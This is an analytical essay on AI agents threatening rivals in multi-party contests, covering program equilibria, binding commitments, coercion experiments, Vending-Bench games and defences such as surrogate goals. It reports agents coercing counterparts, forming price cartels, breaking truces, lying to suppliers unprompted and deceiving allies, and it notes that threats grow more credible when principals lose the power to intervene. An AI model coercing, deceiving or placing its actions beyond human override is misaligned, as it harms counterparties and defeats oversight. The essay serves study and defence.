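Two players can cooperate by each submitting a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical and defects otherwise. A player who submits a different program faces defection and ends up worse off, so neither has a reason to change. This is a program equilibrium, a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing only its own. Tennenholtz proved that such an equilibrium can produce any result that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others combined against it. The programs enforce the result by punishing any player who submits a different program, even if the game is played only once.

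K could submit this program and let L and R read it before they answer:

```
if L and R both accept: agree to the draw
if R refuses: pass
if R accepts and L refuses: act
```

K was indifferent after a refusal, so L had to guess what K would do. Now the program leaves K no choice. L gets a draw by accepting and a loss by refusing, and so does R. K loses no points by using the program, since it would score 0 after a refusal anyway.

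The program also works when carrying out the threat would leave K worse off, a case in which a bare threat would fail. K can safely submit the program because it expects L to accept, so it never expects to have to carry out the threat.

L has to understand the program, though. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a cooperative opponent. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that used randomness. If L mistakes K's threat for harmless code and refuses, the program will carry out the threat anyway, and neither of them gets the draw.

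In practice, L usually can't read K's code. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains that agents using A2A work together without revealing their memory or logic. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore considers partial transparency, where an agent might be able to question a model without seeing inside it, or might know only its family. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation possible, but the paper didn't study threats.

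L could also run a copy of K's model and see how it reacts to a refusal. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes programs that simulate their opponent, which works even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret. Each program has a small chance, ε, of acting without running a simulation, so that two programs don't simulate each other forever. With three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing unless ε is at least one half. Simulating a kingmaker and a rival together is therefore much harder than simulating one opponent.

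### What a prompt proves

If K runs on a language model, K could show L a prompt that tells K to help R if L refuses. This is much weaker evidence than a readable program, because L can't be sure that K is using that prompt, and K's principal could change it afterwards. The model may also not follow the prompt, since "text cannot make it comply", as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) write in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*.

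*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models keep written agreements. Two agents negotiated a catering contract and then had to carry it out over several weeks. They broke the contracts in 16–90% of episodes. The rate fell to 2.8–13.1% when the researchers told them not to or described institutions that would penalise a breach, so prompts can greatly reduce breaches but don't guarantee that agents will keep their agreements.

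When acting leaves K no worse off, K gains nothing by ignoring its prompt. It may therefore be more reliable than these agents, which could gain by breaking their commitments. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) likewise concerns models that break public promises out of self-interest.

A prompt can also make K's threat work without proving that K will follow through, because L only needs to think it likely enough. Suppose L is 60% sure that the prompt is genuine, expects a model with that prompt to obey it 90% of the time, and thinks K would otherwise pass. Then p, the probability L gives to K following through, is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. L should accept a draw worth half a win, since that only requires p to be at least 0.5, but should refuse a draw worth a fifth of a win, since p would have to be at least 0.8.

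### Contracts that execute themselves

Firms already make commitments that depend on what others do. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts and shops' promises to match a competitor's price. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that carries out its terms automatically, so nobody has to decide to honour it.

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) describes such a contract as cutting branches off a game tree. K's contract would cut the branch where K passes after L refuses and the branch where K acts after R refuses. The paper's model assumes that players are never indifferent, so it doesn't directly cover K's tie, but these cuts would remove the tie.

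They also show that deploying a contract first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty one. If K deploys first, L must choose between a draw and a loss. If L deploys first, it can commit to refusing every draw, so K gains nothing from a threat and will pass if acting reduces its payoff at all. If acting doesn't reduce its payoff, K is indifferent, and L may still lose.

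Committing first can also raise K's price. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024), which concerns profit-seeking on blockchains, analyses a market with several vendors and one buyer. The first vendor to commit can charge the buyer the item's full value by making its own strategy depend on the others' commitments. In the bidding example, R's offer let K credibly demand only 70, and K needed a commitment to get 100, which an automatic contract could provide.

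The contract has to control whatever K is threatening to use. K could place a digital licence for its card reader in a contract that transfers it to R at noon on Friday unless L has paid. If the transfer also needs a signature from K's lawyers, the contract does not bind K, because they can withhold it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly says that an agent's commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. A principal that wants its threats believed therefore has a reason to give up its own power to stop them.

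Automatic contracts can also make K's promise more reliable. Ciliberto and colleagues designed a system that holds a payment until an agent supplies a machine-checked proof that it has met the agreed conditions. L could deposit a payment that K receives only if R doesn't get the licence before the deadline. This would reduce r to zero and, with a prize of 100 and p = 0.6, raise the most L should pay from 50 to 60. The system was meant to protect both parties to a deal, and was worked out for one agent under one contract. But it would protect an extorter's deal just as well, provided the conditions can be written precisely.

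### Authority to concede

A card player can agree to a draw on the spot, but L's agent may not have the authority to make a deal. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes how agents sometimes promise things they can't deliver. K can't easily check what L's agent is allowed to agree to, because A2A doesn't specify how an agent should state the limits of its authority. K may end up threatening an agent that can't concede anything. If K has already bound itself with an automatic contract, the contract will help R even though L had no way to comply.

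L's principal might also cancel a concession afterwards. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the EU's AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. K might struggle to hold L's firm to a promise that L had no right to make. A verified link between L and the firm would help, since it could help show that L was acting for the firm.

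These limits protect L from a bare threat, because K has no reason to threaten an agent whose promises are worthless, but they don't protect L when R has made K an outside offer. Suppose K can gain 70 by helping R, and there is a 30% chance that L's principal would cancel its payment to K. L must then promise 100, the full value of winning, to match R's offer. If the chance of cancellation is any higher, K will help R, and L will lose even though it could have afforded to pay K 70.

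K can avoid this problem by demanding something that takes effect at once. A draw ends the contest, and a vote usually can't be withdrawn after the count. K could also ask for money through x402, a system launched in May 2025 that lets software pay for data and services directly. A share of later work would be worse, because L's firm would have time to change its mind.

| Feature of the agents or their system | Effect on K's threat |
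|---|---|
| K has no channel to L | Weakens |
| L can't check what K says about R | Weakens |
| The operator can't see all the conversations | Strengthens |
| Later targets can't see what K did | Weakens |
| L's agent has no time to consult its principal | Strengthens |
| K can change its name cheaply | Weakens |
| K forgets its threats between sessions | Weakens |
| L forgets earlier payments | Strengthens |
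| K's model is known to follow through in similar contests | Strengthens |
| L can read and understand the program that decides for K | Strengthens |
| L can see only K's prompt | Strengthens a little |
| An automatic contract controls K's move | Strengthens |
| A third party holds L's payment until K has kept its promise | Strengthens |
| K's principal can step in and stop it | Weakens |
| L's agent can't grant the concession | Weakens, unless R has made an outside offer |
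| L's principal can cancel the concession | Weakens, unless R has made an outside offer |

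## Do current AI agents make such threats, and do they give in?

The relevant questions are whether AI agents make threats without being told to, whether they make them when told to, whether they follow through if the target refuses, and whether targets give in. These behaviors may not occur together. An agent that threatens readily may never follow through, and its target may give in anyway.

A direct test would put K, L and R in one contest and let K make its threat. In November 2026, Smith and colleagues knew of no earlier study specifically of coercion between AI agents, and their own experiments tested only pairs of agents. In Agent Island, losing players choose between two others, but the study measured whom they favoured, not what they could get in return. For now, most of the evidence comes from threats between two agents and from business simulations where nobody mentioned threats.

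### Threats over a meeting time

In one experiment by Smith and colleagues, two AI assistants had to agree on a meeting time for the people they worked for. The first assistant scored 1 if it got its favourite slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or no meeting at all. When both assistants had instructions to negotiate fairly, almost every negotiation ended in a compromise, and the first assistant got its favourite slot only 2.7% of the time.

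The researchers then told the first assistant to use coercion and gave it two ways to do harm. It could put a review on the permanent record of the other assistant's principal, where the principal's managers would see it. It could also report the other assistant for misconduct, which might get that assistant suspended. The other assistant received a notice whenever the first assistant did either.

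| Target | Coercer got its favourite slot | No deal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 26% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79% | 20% |
| All targets | 53.5% | 44.7% |

Coercion raised the first assistant's mean score only from 0.51 to 0.54, because losses from meetings that never happened offset most of the gains from winning its favourite slots. A compromise was worth 0.5, so a coercer that refused to compromise scored higher only if the target gave in more than about half the time. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma gave in that often, but Claude Sonnet didn't. Coercion raised the first assistant's score in nine of the 18 pairs of models and lowered it in seven.

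The 44.7% is an upper bound. A configuration mistake capped these negotiations at eight messages instead of twelve, and every one that ended without a deal had reached that limit. Some of those targets might have given in with four more messages.

The assistant gave up a compromise worth 0.5 whenever its threat failed, but K is losing anyway. A 13% chance of success against a target like Claude Sonnet is therefore too low to justify a threat by the assistant, but high enough for K, provided that making the threat doesn't leave K worse off.

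L would also have more to lose than these targets did. They risked a bad review or a suspension, which might not have affected the task they were working on, whereas L would lose the contest itself. That could make L more willing to give in, but this is a guess, since the experiment didn't vary the size of the harm.

### Was it the threat or the stubbornness?

The coercers had orders not to give up their favourite slot, suggest another, or argue about the merits. A target may therefore have given in to avoid the review, or just because it concluded that the other assistant would never compromise.

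Another group of assistants were told to hold out for their favourite slot and use honest persuasion, and they had no way to do harm. They got the slot 36.3% of the time and ended without a deal 34.9% of the time, so holding out can win the favourite slot without any threat. The difference between 53.5% and 36.3% doesn't isolate the effect of threats, though, because the persuaders could argue, could sometimes give way and had four more messages.

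The problem is clearer with the Claude models, which almost never threatened even when told to. Across all the experiments with those instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made threats in only four runs out of 2,240, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 17 out of 2,221. All 21 threats came in the scheduling task. One of these two models was the coercer in six of the 18 pairs, so explicit threats can explain very little of what happened in those six.

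Other models were much more willing to make threats. In the paper's tests of AI reviewers, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 did so in nearly every run, but the reviewers usually pointed out the coercion and disregarded it.

Threats may also make a target less willing to compromise. Claude Sonnet offered a slot acceptable to both sides in 94% of its negotiations with persuaders but in only 27% of those with coercers. The negotiations with coercers were shorter, which may explain some of the difference. If the rest is a reaction to pressure, K would do better to describe R's real offer politely than to threaten.

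### Evidence on follow-through

Good evidence on whether agents carry out their threats is harder to find. Smith and colleagues cite wargame studies in which language models made threats and carried them out. But an agent playing a country in a wargame may have ordinary reasons to attack, such as gaining territory. The credibility of K's bare threat depends on what an agent does when it has nothing to gain.

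The scheduling assistants did have tools for hurting their targets, but using one doesn't always mean following through on a threat. A coercer might file a bad review at the start, before the target has refused anything, to show that it is serious.

Runs in which the coercer escalated, increasing the pressure as the negotiation went on, had the worst results, scoring 0.40 below the level of fair negotiation. Escalating may have hardened the targets' resistance, but it's at least as likely that the coercers escalated because the targets had already refused. If so, the low scores suggest that some agents keep up the pressure after a refusal, though we can't tell from them how often an agent backs down instead.

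### A threatening agent in a group of four

A year earlier, *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied threats as one of six ways an agent can undermine a group. Four agents shared a resource, such as a lake of fish. In each round they talked and then decided how much to take. The simulation lasted 12 rounds, or ended early if they took so much that the resource ran out.

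One agent followed a script. Before the simulation began, a program drafted several plans, rejected any that didn't fit the intended behaviour, and chose the best of the rest. It revised the plan after every round based on the conversation. In the threat condition, the scripted agent used direct or conditional threats to push the others into giving up resources or accepting bad terms.

When all four agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini without a script, the resource lasted all 12 rounds and no agent overused it. With one scripted agent, the resource lasted 5.2 rounds on average across the six behaviours, and the agents took more than the sustainable amount in 34% of their decisions. The average amount each agent collected fell from 120 units to 48.

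Threats did a moderate amount of damage compared with the scripted agent's other tactics. The resource ran out almost at once when the agent was greedy or grabbed a large share first. It lasted moderately long under threats or panic buying, and longer when the agent lied about its intentions. Punishment did the least damage, because the agent punished others only when they overused the resource.

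It isn't clear how much of the damage came from the threats themselves, because each plan set both what the scripted agent would say and how many fish it would take. If the other agents gave in and caught fewer fish, the stock would have collapsed only because the scripted agent took more than they gave up. If they ignored the threats and fished as before, the scripted agent's extra catch could have caused the collapse by itself. A quick collapse could happen in either case, so we can't use it to measure how often agents give in.

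Groups running on Mistral 7B exhausted the resource after one round even without a scripted agent, so adding an uncooperative member could hardly make things worse. None of the simulations had a kingmaker, because an empty lake hurts the agent that made the threats along with everyone else.

### What agents do when nobody mentions threats

Evidence on unprompted behaviour comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Their instructions are to make money.

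In July 2026, the company published results from games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes one incident in which all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

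Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol, because undercutting was competitive and not fraudulent. It then matched Sol's price of $2.14. Sol complained to the simulation's management and asked it to penalise or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement, which Sol had broken first. Management answered every message with the same automatic reply, saying that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, and it never acted.

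Sol's complaint resembles K's threat in that Sol tried to get a third party to hurt a competitor. But Sol complained after the event and asked nothing of Opus. If an agent had threatened to complain unless Opus raised its price, that would have been a real threat, although an empty one, because management never did anything.

Broken agreements were common in these games. Opus 5 broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Opus may have made more truces than the others, so these counts don't measure how reliably each model keeps its word. Still, an L dealing with Opus would have had good reason to withhold payment until K could no longer help R.

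The models also used rewards and dependence to influence prices. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported that Opus 5 offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, an account of earlier games, describes how Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. An agent that controls a rival's supplies could later threaten to cut them off, and it wouldn't need a second rival to do so.

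### Why the last-placed agent made no demand

In none of these incidents did a trailing agent threaten to help one rival unless the other paid, although Kimi K3 seems to have been in a position to do so. TechFeed gives the final balances in the July Arena as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. (The $11,182 that TechRepublic and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) present as Opus's result in competition was its average when it ran a machine alone.)

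On those balances, Sol was L and Opus was R. Kimi could have put Opus in first place by giving it a little over $400, and had more than enough money to do so. Kimi could also email Sol and receive a payment from it.

Kimi's aims may explain why it made no such threat. If only first place counted, a payment from Sol would have helped Kimi only if it put Kimi in front. If Kimi wanted as much money as possible, it would have gained from any payment, but carrying out the threat would have cost it $400, so Sol could have ignored the threat. Kimi would also have needed to know how close the two leaders were. The results also can't rule out that the idea never occurred to Kimi.

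Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its two opponents in the September games did not collude either. These three models played only four Arena games together, so this is weak evidence that the behaviour has ended permanently, but it shows that a new version can act very differently from the last.

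But all three newer models lied to suppliers, and some of their lies closely resemble what K might tell L. Opus 5.5 was paying one supplier $1.35 per soda. It told a second supplier that its current one charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. In another run, it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as what its last distributor had charged. Andon Labs counted a false figure as a lie only if the model had the true one in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

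A K that invents an offer from R uses the same tactic, and these models used it on suppliers without any instruction to lie.

An AI agent that manages another may coerce it unprompted. TechRepublic mentions a Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst escalation across the models tested. But a manager's power comes from its position, and K has no such authority over L.

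### Losing players in games

So Long Sucker is one of two games that have attracted AI researchers because players must make deals they can't enforce. John Nash, Lloyd Shapley, Martin Shubik and Mel Hausner devised it for four players. Players capture one another's chips, and a player who has to move but has no chips is out unless somebody hands one over. A player with a spare chip can therefore decide whether a rival survives. Researchers have mostly used versions played by language models to study deception, and a record of who lied and who won doesn't show whether a player who was bound to lose tried to bargain with its last move.

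A 2025 game of Diplomacy between language models, which Alex Duffy described in the newsletter Every, came closer to the kingmaker's position. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning, and Claude Opus 4 was its ally. OpenAI's o3 persuaded Claude to change sides by promising a four-way draw, although that version of the game allowed only a single winner. Claude helped stop Gemini, and o3 then eliminated Claude and won.

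In this game, Gemini was L, o3 was R, and Claude was a weaker player whose support mattered to both. Claude could have asked Gemini for a concession in return for staying loyal, or asked o3 for something immediately useful. Instead, o3 took the initiative and exploited Claude with a worthless offer.

### An experiment that an operator could run

An operator could test the kingmaker threat with a short contest. L will win a prize worth 100 to it unless K helps R, which values the prize at 80. K can't win the prize but keeps any money it receives, and its score is the amount it ends up with. After a few rounds of messages, K either helps R or passes.

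The operator would vary three things:

- **The cost of follow-through.** Helping R costs K either nothing or 10.
- **The channel.** K can write to L privately, or all three agents read every message.
- **The outside offer.** R either can or can't make K a binding offer.

A neutral program should hold any payments from L and R, releasing L's only if K passes and R's only if K helps. Otherwise K could take both payments, and if L refused to pay, the operator wouldn't know whether L doubted the threat or the promise.

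For agents that care only about their own money and reason perfectly, the earlier sections give these predictions:

| Cost to K of helping R | Can R make an offer? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | K is indifferent, so L's payment depends on what it expects K to do |
| 10 | No | L pays nothing and K passes |
| 0 | Yes | L pays about 80 |
| 10 | Yes | L pays about 70 |

The second row is the most informative. If L pays in that case, the threat has worked even though K had no reason to carry it out. If L refuses and K helps R anyway, K has given up 10 to punish L, as some models seem willing to do in the ultimatum game.

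Whether messages are private or public should matter most when R can't make an offer but L doesn't know this, because K can then invent an offer from R in a private message. Comparing the two settings would measure how often K lies about R and how much L gives up because of the lie.

K's instructions should explain the scores and the possible moves without mentioning threats, so that any threat K makes against L is unprompted. In a separate set of runs, the operator could tell K to threaten L, which would measure K's willingness to obey. The operator should also hide which company made each model and have each model play every role, so that K's preference for a particular model isn't mistaken for carrying out a threat.

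The operator would need to record the following:

1. *Threats:* the share of runs in which K tells L that it will help R unless L gives it something. A truthful report of R's offer should go in a separate category, because it is a warning.
2. *Concessions:* how often L pays and how much.
3. *Follow-through:* how often K helps R after L has refused, compared with how often it helps R when it has made no demand.

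The comparison in the last item is needed because K hasn't carried out its threat if it would have helped R anyway. For example, if K helps R in 50% of runs after a refusal and in 45% of runs where it never asked for money, L's refusal made little difference.

### How many runs it would take

Suppose K threatens L in 10% of runs when helping R costs 10, and in 20% when it costs nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, the operator needs about

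n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

runs in each condition, or roughly 200. With 100, the chance of detecting it would be only about one half. Telling 5% from 10% would take more than 400.

The three factors make eight combinations, so 200 runs of each comes to 1,600. An operator that wanted only the average effect of each factor could manage with 50 runs per combination, which would still give 200 runs for each cost, each channel and each type of offer. But the averages could mislead, because the cost of 10 should make a bare threat ineffective and barely affect one backed by a real offer, and averaging over the two would hide this difference.

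A short contest also keeps the experiment affordable. Andon Labs paid $104 in fees to run one agent for a simulated year in Vending-Bench with GPT-6 Sol, and $810 with the more powerful GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 1,600 runs would cost about $166,000 with Sol or $1.3 million with Astra, even with only one agent in each run.

Follow-through needs to be measured in a separate stage. If K threatens in 20% of 200 runs and L refuses half the time, the operator will see only 20 refusals. An observed follow-through rate of 50% would then be compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 72%. It would be more efficient to save the conversations that include a threat, add a refusal from L, and ask K for its last move many times, because each repeat takes one decision instead of a whole contest.

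Testing whether agents give in would need a similar stage. Every L should receive the same prewritten threat, while a comparison group receives the same request for money without the threat. Only the difference in concessions between the two groups would be due to the threat. This would avoid the problem in the scheduling experiment, where threats and a refusal to compromise always came together.

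Repeating one contest 200 times shows how consistently a model behaves in that contest, but not how it would act in another. The operator should therefore use several contests, such as a tender, a committee vote and a shared project, and rerun them whenever it replaces the model. It could also use them to test a defence, such as a surrogate goal, by comparing how often L gives in with and without it.

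## How should a threatened agent respond?

L's agent has to work out whether a message is a threat or an ordinary offer before answering it. A supplier may truthfully say that it will sell its stock to R unless L buys it first, and K can make a threat in almost the same words. L's agent will miss purchases it should have made if it always refuses, and it will reward threats if it always pays.

### Threats and ordinary bargaining

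The philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion set the terms for most later work on the distinction between threats and offers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*. On Nozick's account, K coerces L into paying if K says that refusing will bring some bad consequence, L believes it, and L pays at least partly to avoid that consequence. Nozick compared the consequence with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". K is making a threat if refusing would leave L worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it wouldn't.

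Suppose K's firm, which was disqualified from the city's tender, licenses its card reader to anyone who pays. R would then normally get the reader, and K is offering L the chance to buy it first. But if K had no plans to license the reader and would do so only because L refused to pay, K is making a threat.

The baseline is often hard to determine. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip one beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to count in every case, but then L could call any sale to R a threat.

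Harry Frankfurt raised another difficulty, summarised in the ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026). A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer, not threatening them. Markets for AI agents are also so new that they may have no usual course of events to compare with.

A moral baseline doesn't settle K's case either. Alan Wertheimer counted a proposal as a threat only if it would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, which often means violating its rights. K has a right to license its own card reader to R. But people can also use lawful acts for blackmail. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* describes someone who threatens to report a crime unless the criminal enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting the crime is legitimate, but on some views the threat is wrong because it ties the report to that demand.

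L can distinguish a threat from bargaining, without judging what is normal or right, by asking whether K would still help R for its own gain if K had no way to influence L, for example because L's agent was offline until the contest ended. If K would, its message describes a real alternative and L is bargaining. If K would not, it is proposing to help R only because of L's refusal, and L is facing a threat.

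Another handout from the same course, *Coercion* (2026), gives four versions of a case in which an employer says it will close if its workers elect a union. The last column shows how the test applies to each version.

| What the employer would prefer after a union win | Why it speaks | The handout's verdict | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| To stay open, but it has committed itself to closing | To deter the vote | Threat | Threat |
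| Neither | To deter the vote | Threat | Threat |
| To close | To deter the vote | Disputed, perhaps a warning | Not a threat |
| To close | Only to inform | Warning | Not a threat |

A kingmaker that gains nothing by helping R is like the employer with no preference. Under the test, the speaker's motive for speaking doesn't matter, which settles the disputed case. This is useful to L because L can look for evidence of what K would gain but can't easily find out why K sent the message.

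The test also applies to the amount demanded. In the earlier bidding example, K could make a profit of 70 by helping R, so a demand for 70 is ordinary bargaining, but a demand for 100 is partly a threat.

The test can miss pressure that K applied earlier. Suppose K bought up every other card reader on the market so that L would have to deal with K. K would now sell to R anyway, so its message passes the test. David Zimmerman argued that a proposal like this can still be coercive, because the right comparison is with the position L would be in if K hadn't interfered.

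### Five possible responses

Suppose that giving in costs L 30, losing costs it 100, and K follows through after 60% of refusals.

| Response | Cost to L when K threatens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | 30 | Attracts more threats |
| Always refuse | 60 on average | Doesn't deter a K that will help R regardless |
| Outbid R | About what K would clear by helping R | Wastes money if R has made no offer |
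| Refer the matter to the principal | A delay, then whatever the principal decides | K can leave too little time |
| Adopt a surrogate goal | 30 if L gives in, and ideally nothing if it doesn't | K may prefer its real threat |

If L will face only one threat, conceding is better than refusing, because 30 is less than 60.

Outbidding R makes sense only when R has made K a real offer, so L should ask for proof. Smith and colleagues found that lies influenced AI agents more than threats did. In three settings where one agent had to approve or reject another's request, telling the requesting agent to deceive raised approvals by 31 percentage points, compared with 19 for telling it to persuade and 6 for telling it to coerce. Some of each increase came from giving the requesting agent more chances to ask. The approving agents never cited an explicit threat as their reason for agreeing. L may therefore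 be at more risk from a false claim about R's offer than from an open threat.

If L's agent refers the threat to its principal, it still needs a rule for when nobody answers in time. A rule of giving in gives K a reason to send the threat just before the deadline, while K gains nothing by waiting if the rule is to refuse.

### When refusing pays

An agent may lose less by conceding once a threat has arrived, but conceding can also bring more threats. Suppose K-type agents threaten L in half of its games if they know it concedes. L then loses an average of 0.5 × 30 = 15 per game by conceding. If L always refuses, it loses an average of 0.6 × 100 = 60 per threat, so it loses less by refusing if threats come in fewer than 15/60, or 25%, of games.

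In general, refusing is cheaper when

(threat rate if L refuses) ÷ (threat rate if L concedes) < x ÷ pV,

where x is the concession, p is the chance of follow-through and V is what L loses if R wins. Here the right-hand side is 30/60, so refusing must cut the number of threats by more than half. The result is sensitive to the numbers:

| Change to the example | Refusing is cheaper if threats come in fewer than |
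|---|---|
| None | 25% of games |
| K takes the money and helps R anyway 10% of the time | 33% |
| K follows through 90% of the time | 17% |
| The concession costs only 10 | 8% |
| K follows through 20% of the time | 75% |

In the last row, L loses less by refusing even if that deters nobody, because L would face threats in only 50% of games if it conceded. The third row may be the most realistic. An agent that still threatens a known refuser may be unusually determined, so the follow-through rate could rise as the number of threats falls.

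Refusal deters only the agents that know about it. If those agents never threaten L, and the others still do so in half of their games, L does better by refusing when more than half of the agents know. L may also need time to become known for refusing. Suppose refusing doesn't affect the threat rate for ten games and then cuts it to 10%. L loses an extra 15 per game, or 150 over those ten games, and then saves 9 per game. It needs about 27 games in all to recover the loss, so an agent that expects to play only 20 should concede.

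Some decision theorists think L should choose a policy for responding to threats instead of deciding afresh for each one. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent should pick the best rule for responding to whatever it might observe, and conclude that it should refuse a certain kind of blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Their agent, Fiona, faces a blackmailer who predicts how she will respond and leaves her alone if he expects her to refuse. In one version, he has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that she will pay. Fiona refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter, because she would get more such letters if she were an agent that pays.

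If K-type agents misjudged L that rarely, L would lose only 0.0009 × 60, or about 0.05, per game by refusing. The argument is much weaker when they can't predict L well. L must also refuse even when doing so lowers its payoff at the time, so it has the same credibility problem that K has with a bare threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI system could publicly change its own goals so that giving in to blackmail would be a serious loss. A simpler way to make the refusal credible is to let K read the rule that L's agent follows.

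### Kingmakers that refusal doesn't deter

A policy of refusing can't deter K if K has already bound itself. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) illustrates the advantage of moving first with a story in which Britain must respond to commitments an enemy has already made. If K's automatic contract will give R the card reader unless L pays, L loses 100 by refusing and 30 by conceding. L's policy helps only if K checks it before signing the contract.

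Refusal also doesn't deter a K that R is paying. If L refuses to bid against R, it loses 100, when it could have kept K on its side for 70.

A K with nothing to lose may also keep making threats. It will lose the contest anyway, so if sending a threat carries no penalty, even a 1% chance of payment is a reason to send one. Refusing denies K a gain but doesn't leave it worse off for having tried, so the threat rate may never fall below 25%. L could make threats risky for K by reporting every one, provided somebody acts on the reports.

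### Surrogate goals

Unlike the other responses, which are ways to avoid paying or losing, a surrogate goal is meant to make a failed negotiation harmless. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Tobias Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and comes to care strongly about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extorter can then threaten to make the sphere. The target may still give in and pay, but if they refuse and the extorter carries out the threat, the extorter makes a sphere instead of killing someone.

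*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could behave this way. In its main example, Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business. Bob has his agent treat a threat to burn $100 as equally serious. Burning the money costs Alice just as much, and her chance of getting what she wants stays the same, but Bob's business suffers no damage if his agent refuses. This works only if Alice believes the agent will respond the same way to both threats.

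The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. Each came with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. They compared four methods, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus:

- **Simple prompting:** instructions explain the surrogate goal to the model.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on examples teaches the model to answer both kinds of threat alike. The researchers did this only with GPT-3.5.
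- **Three-step scaffolding:** a program asks the model whether the message contains a surrogate threat, has it translate any such threat into the ordinary one, and then asks for a response to the translation. Each step happens in a separate conversation, so the model doesn't see the surrogate threat when it decides.
- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator:** this uses the same three steps, but with a model trained for the translation.

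Fine-tuning made the model's responses to surrogate threats most closely match its original responses to ordinary threats. Three-step scaffolding was almost as effective, and simple prompting was much less so. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats and gave usable three-step results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

Scaffolding had the fewest side effects. The researchers also tested the models on 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, so an agent shouldn't waste effort on its surrogate goal. Scaffolding changed the models' choices by at most about 1–5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5% when the models reasoned in writing first and by more than 10% when they didn't. Simple prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some capability tests, mostly because the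 model refused more questions, and made GPT-4 refuse far more questions about its opinions.

All three models are now several generations old, so a current model might follow the simple prompt better. The experiment also tested only the target's responses, not whether a threatening agent would switch to the harmless threat.

Before adding a surrogate goal, Oesterheld and colleagues had to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, because even strong models had often given in to them as readily as to real ones. L's agent should therefore check whether K's proposed action would hurt it at all.

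### Why a kingmaker may ignore a surrogate goal

K will switch to a surrogate threat only if it would lose slightly less by carrying it out than by carrying out the real one. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* makes this difference part of the method. If K would lose 10 by helping R, L's agent could take a threat by K to burn 9 just as seriously. K would prefer that threat, and L would still win if K carried it out.

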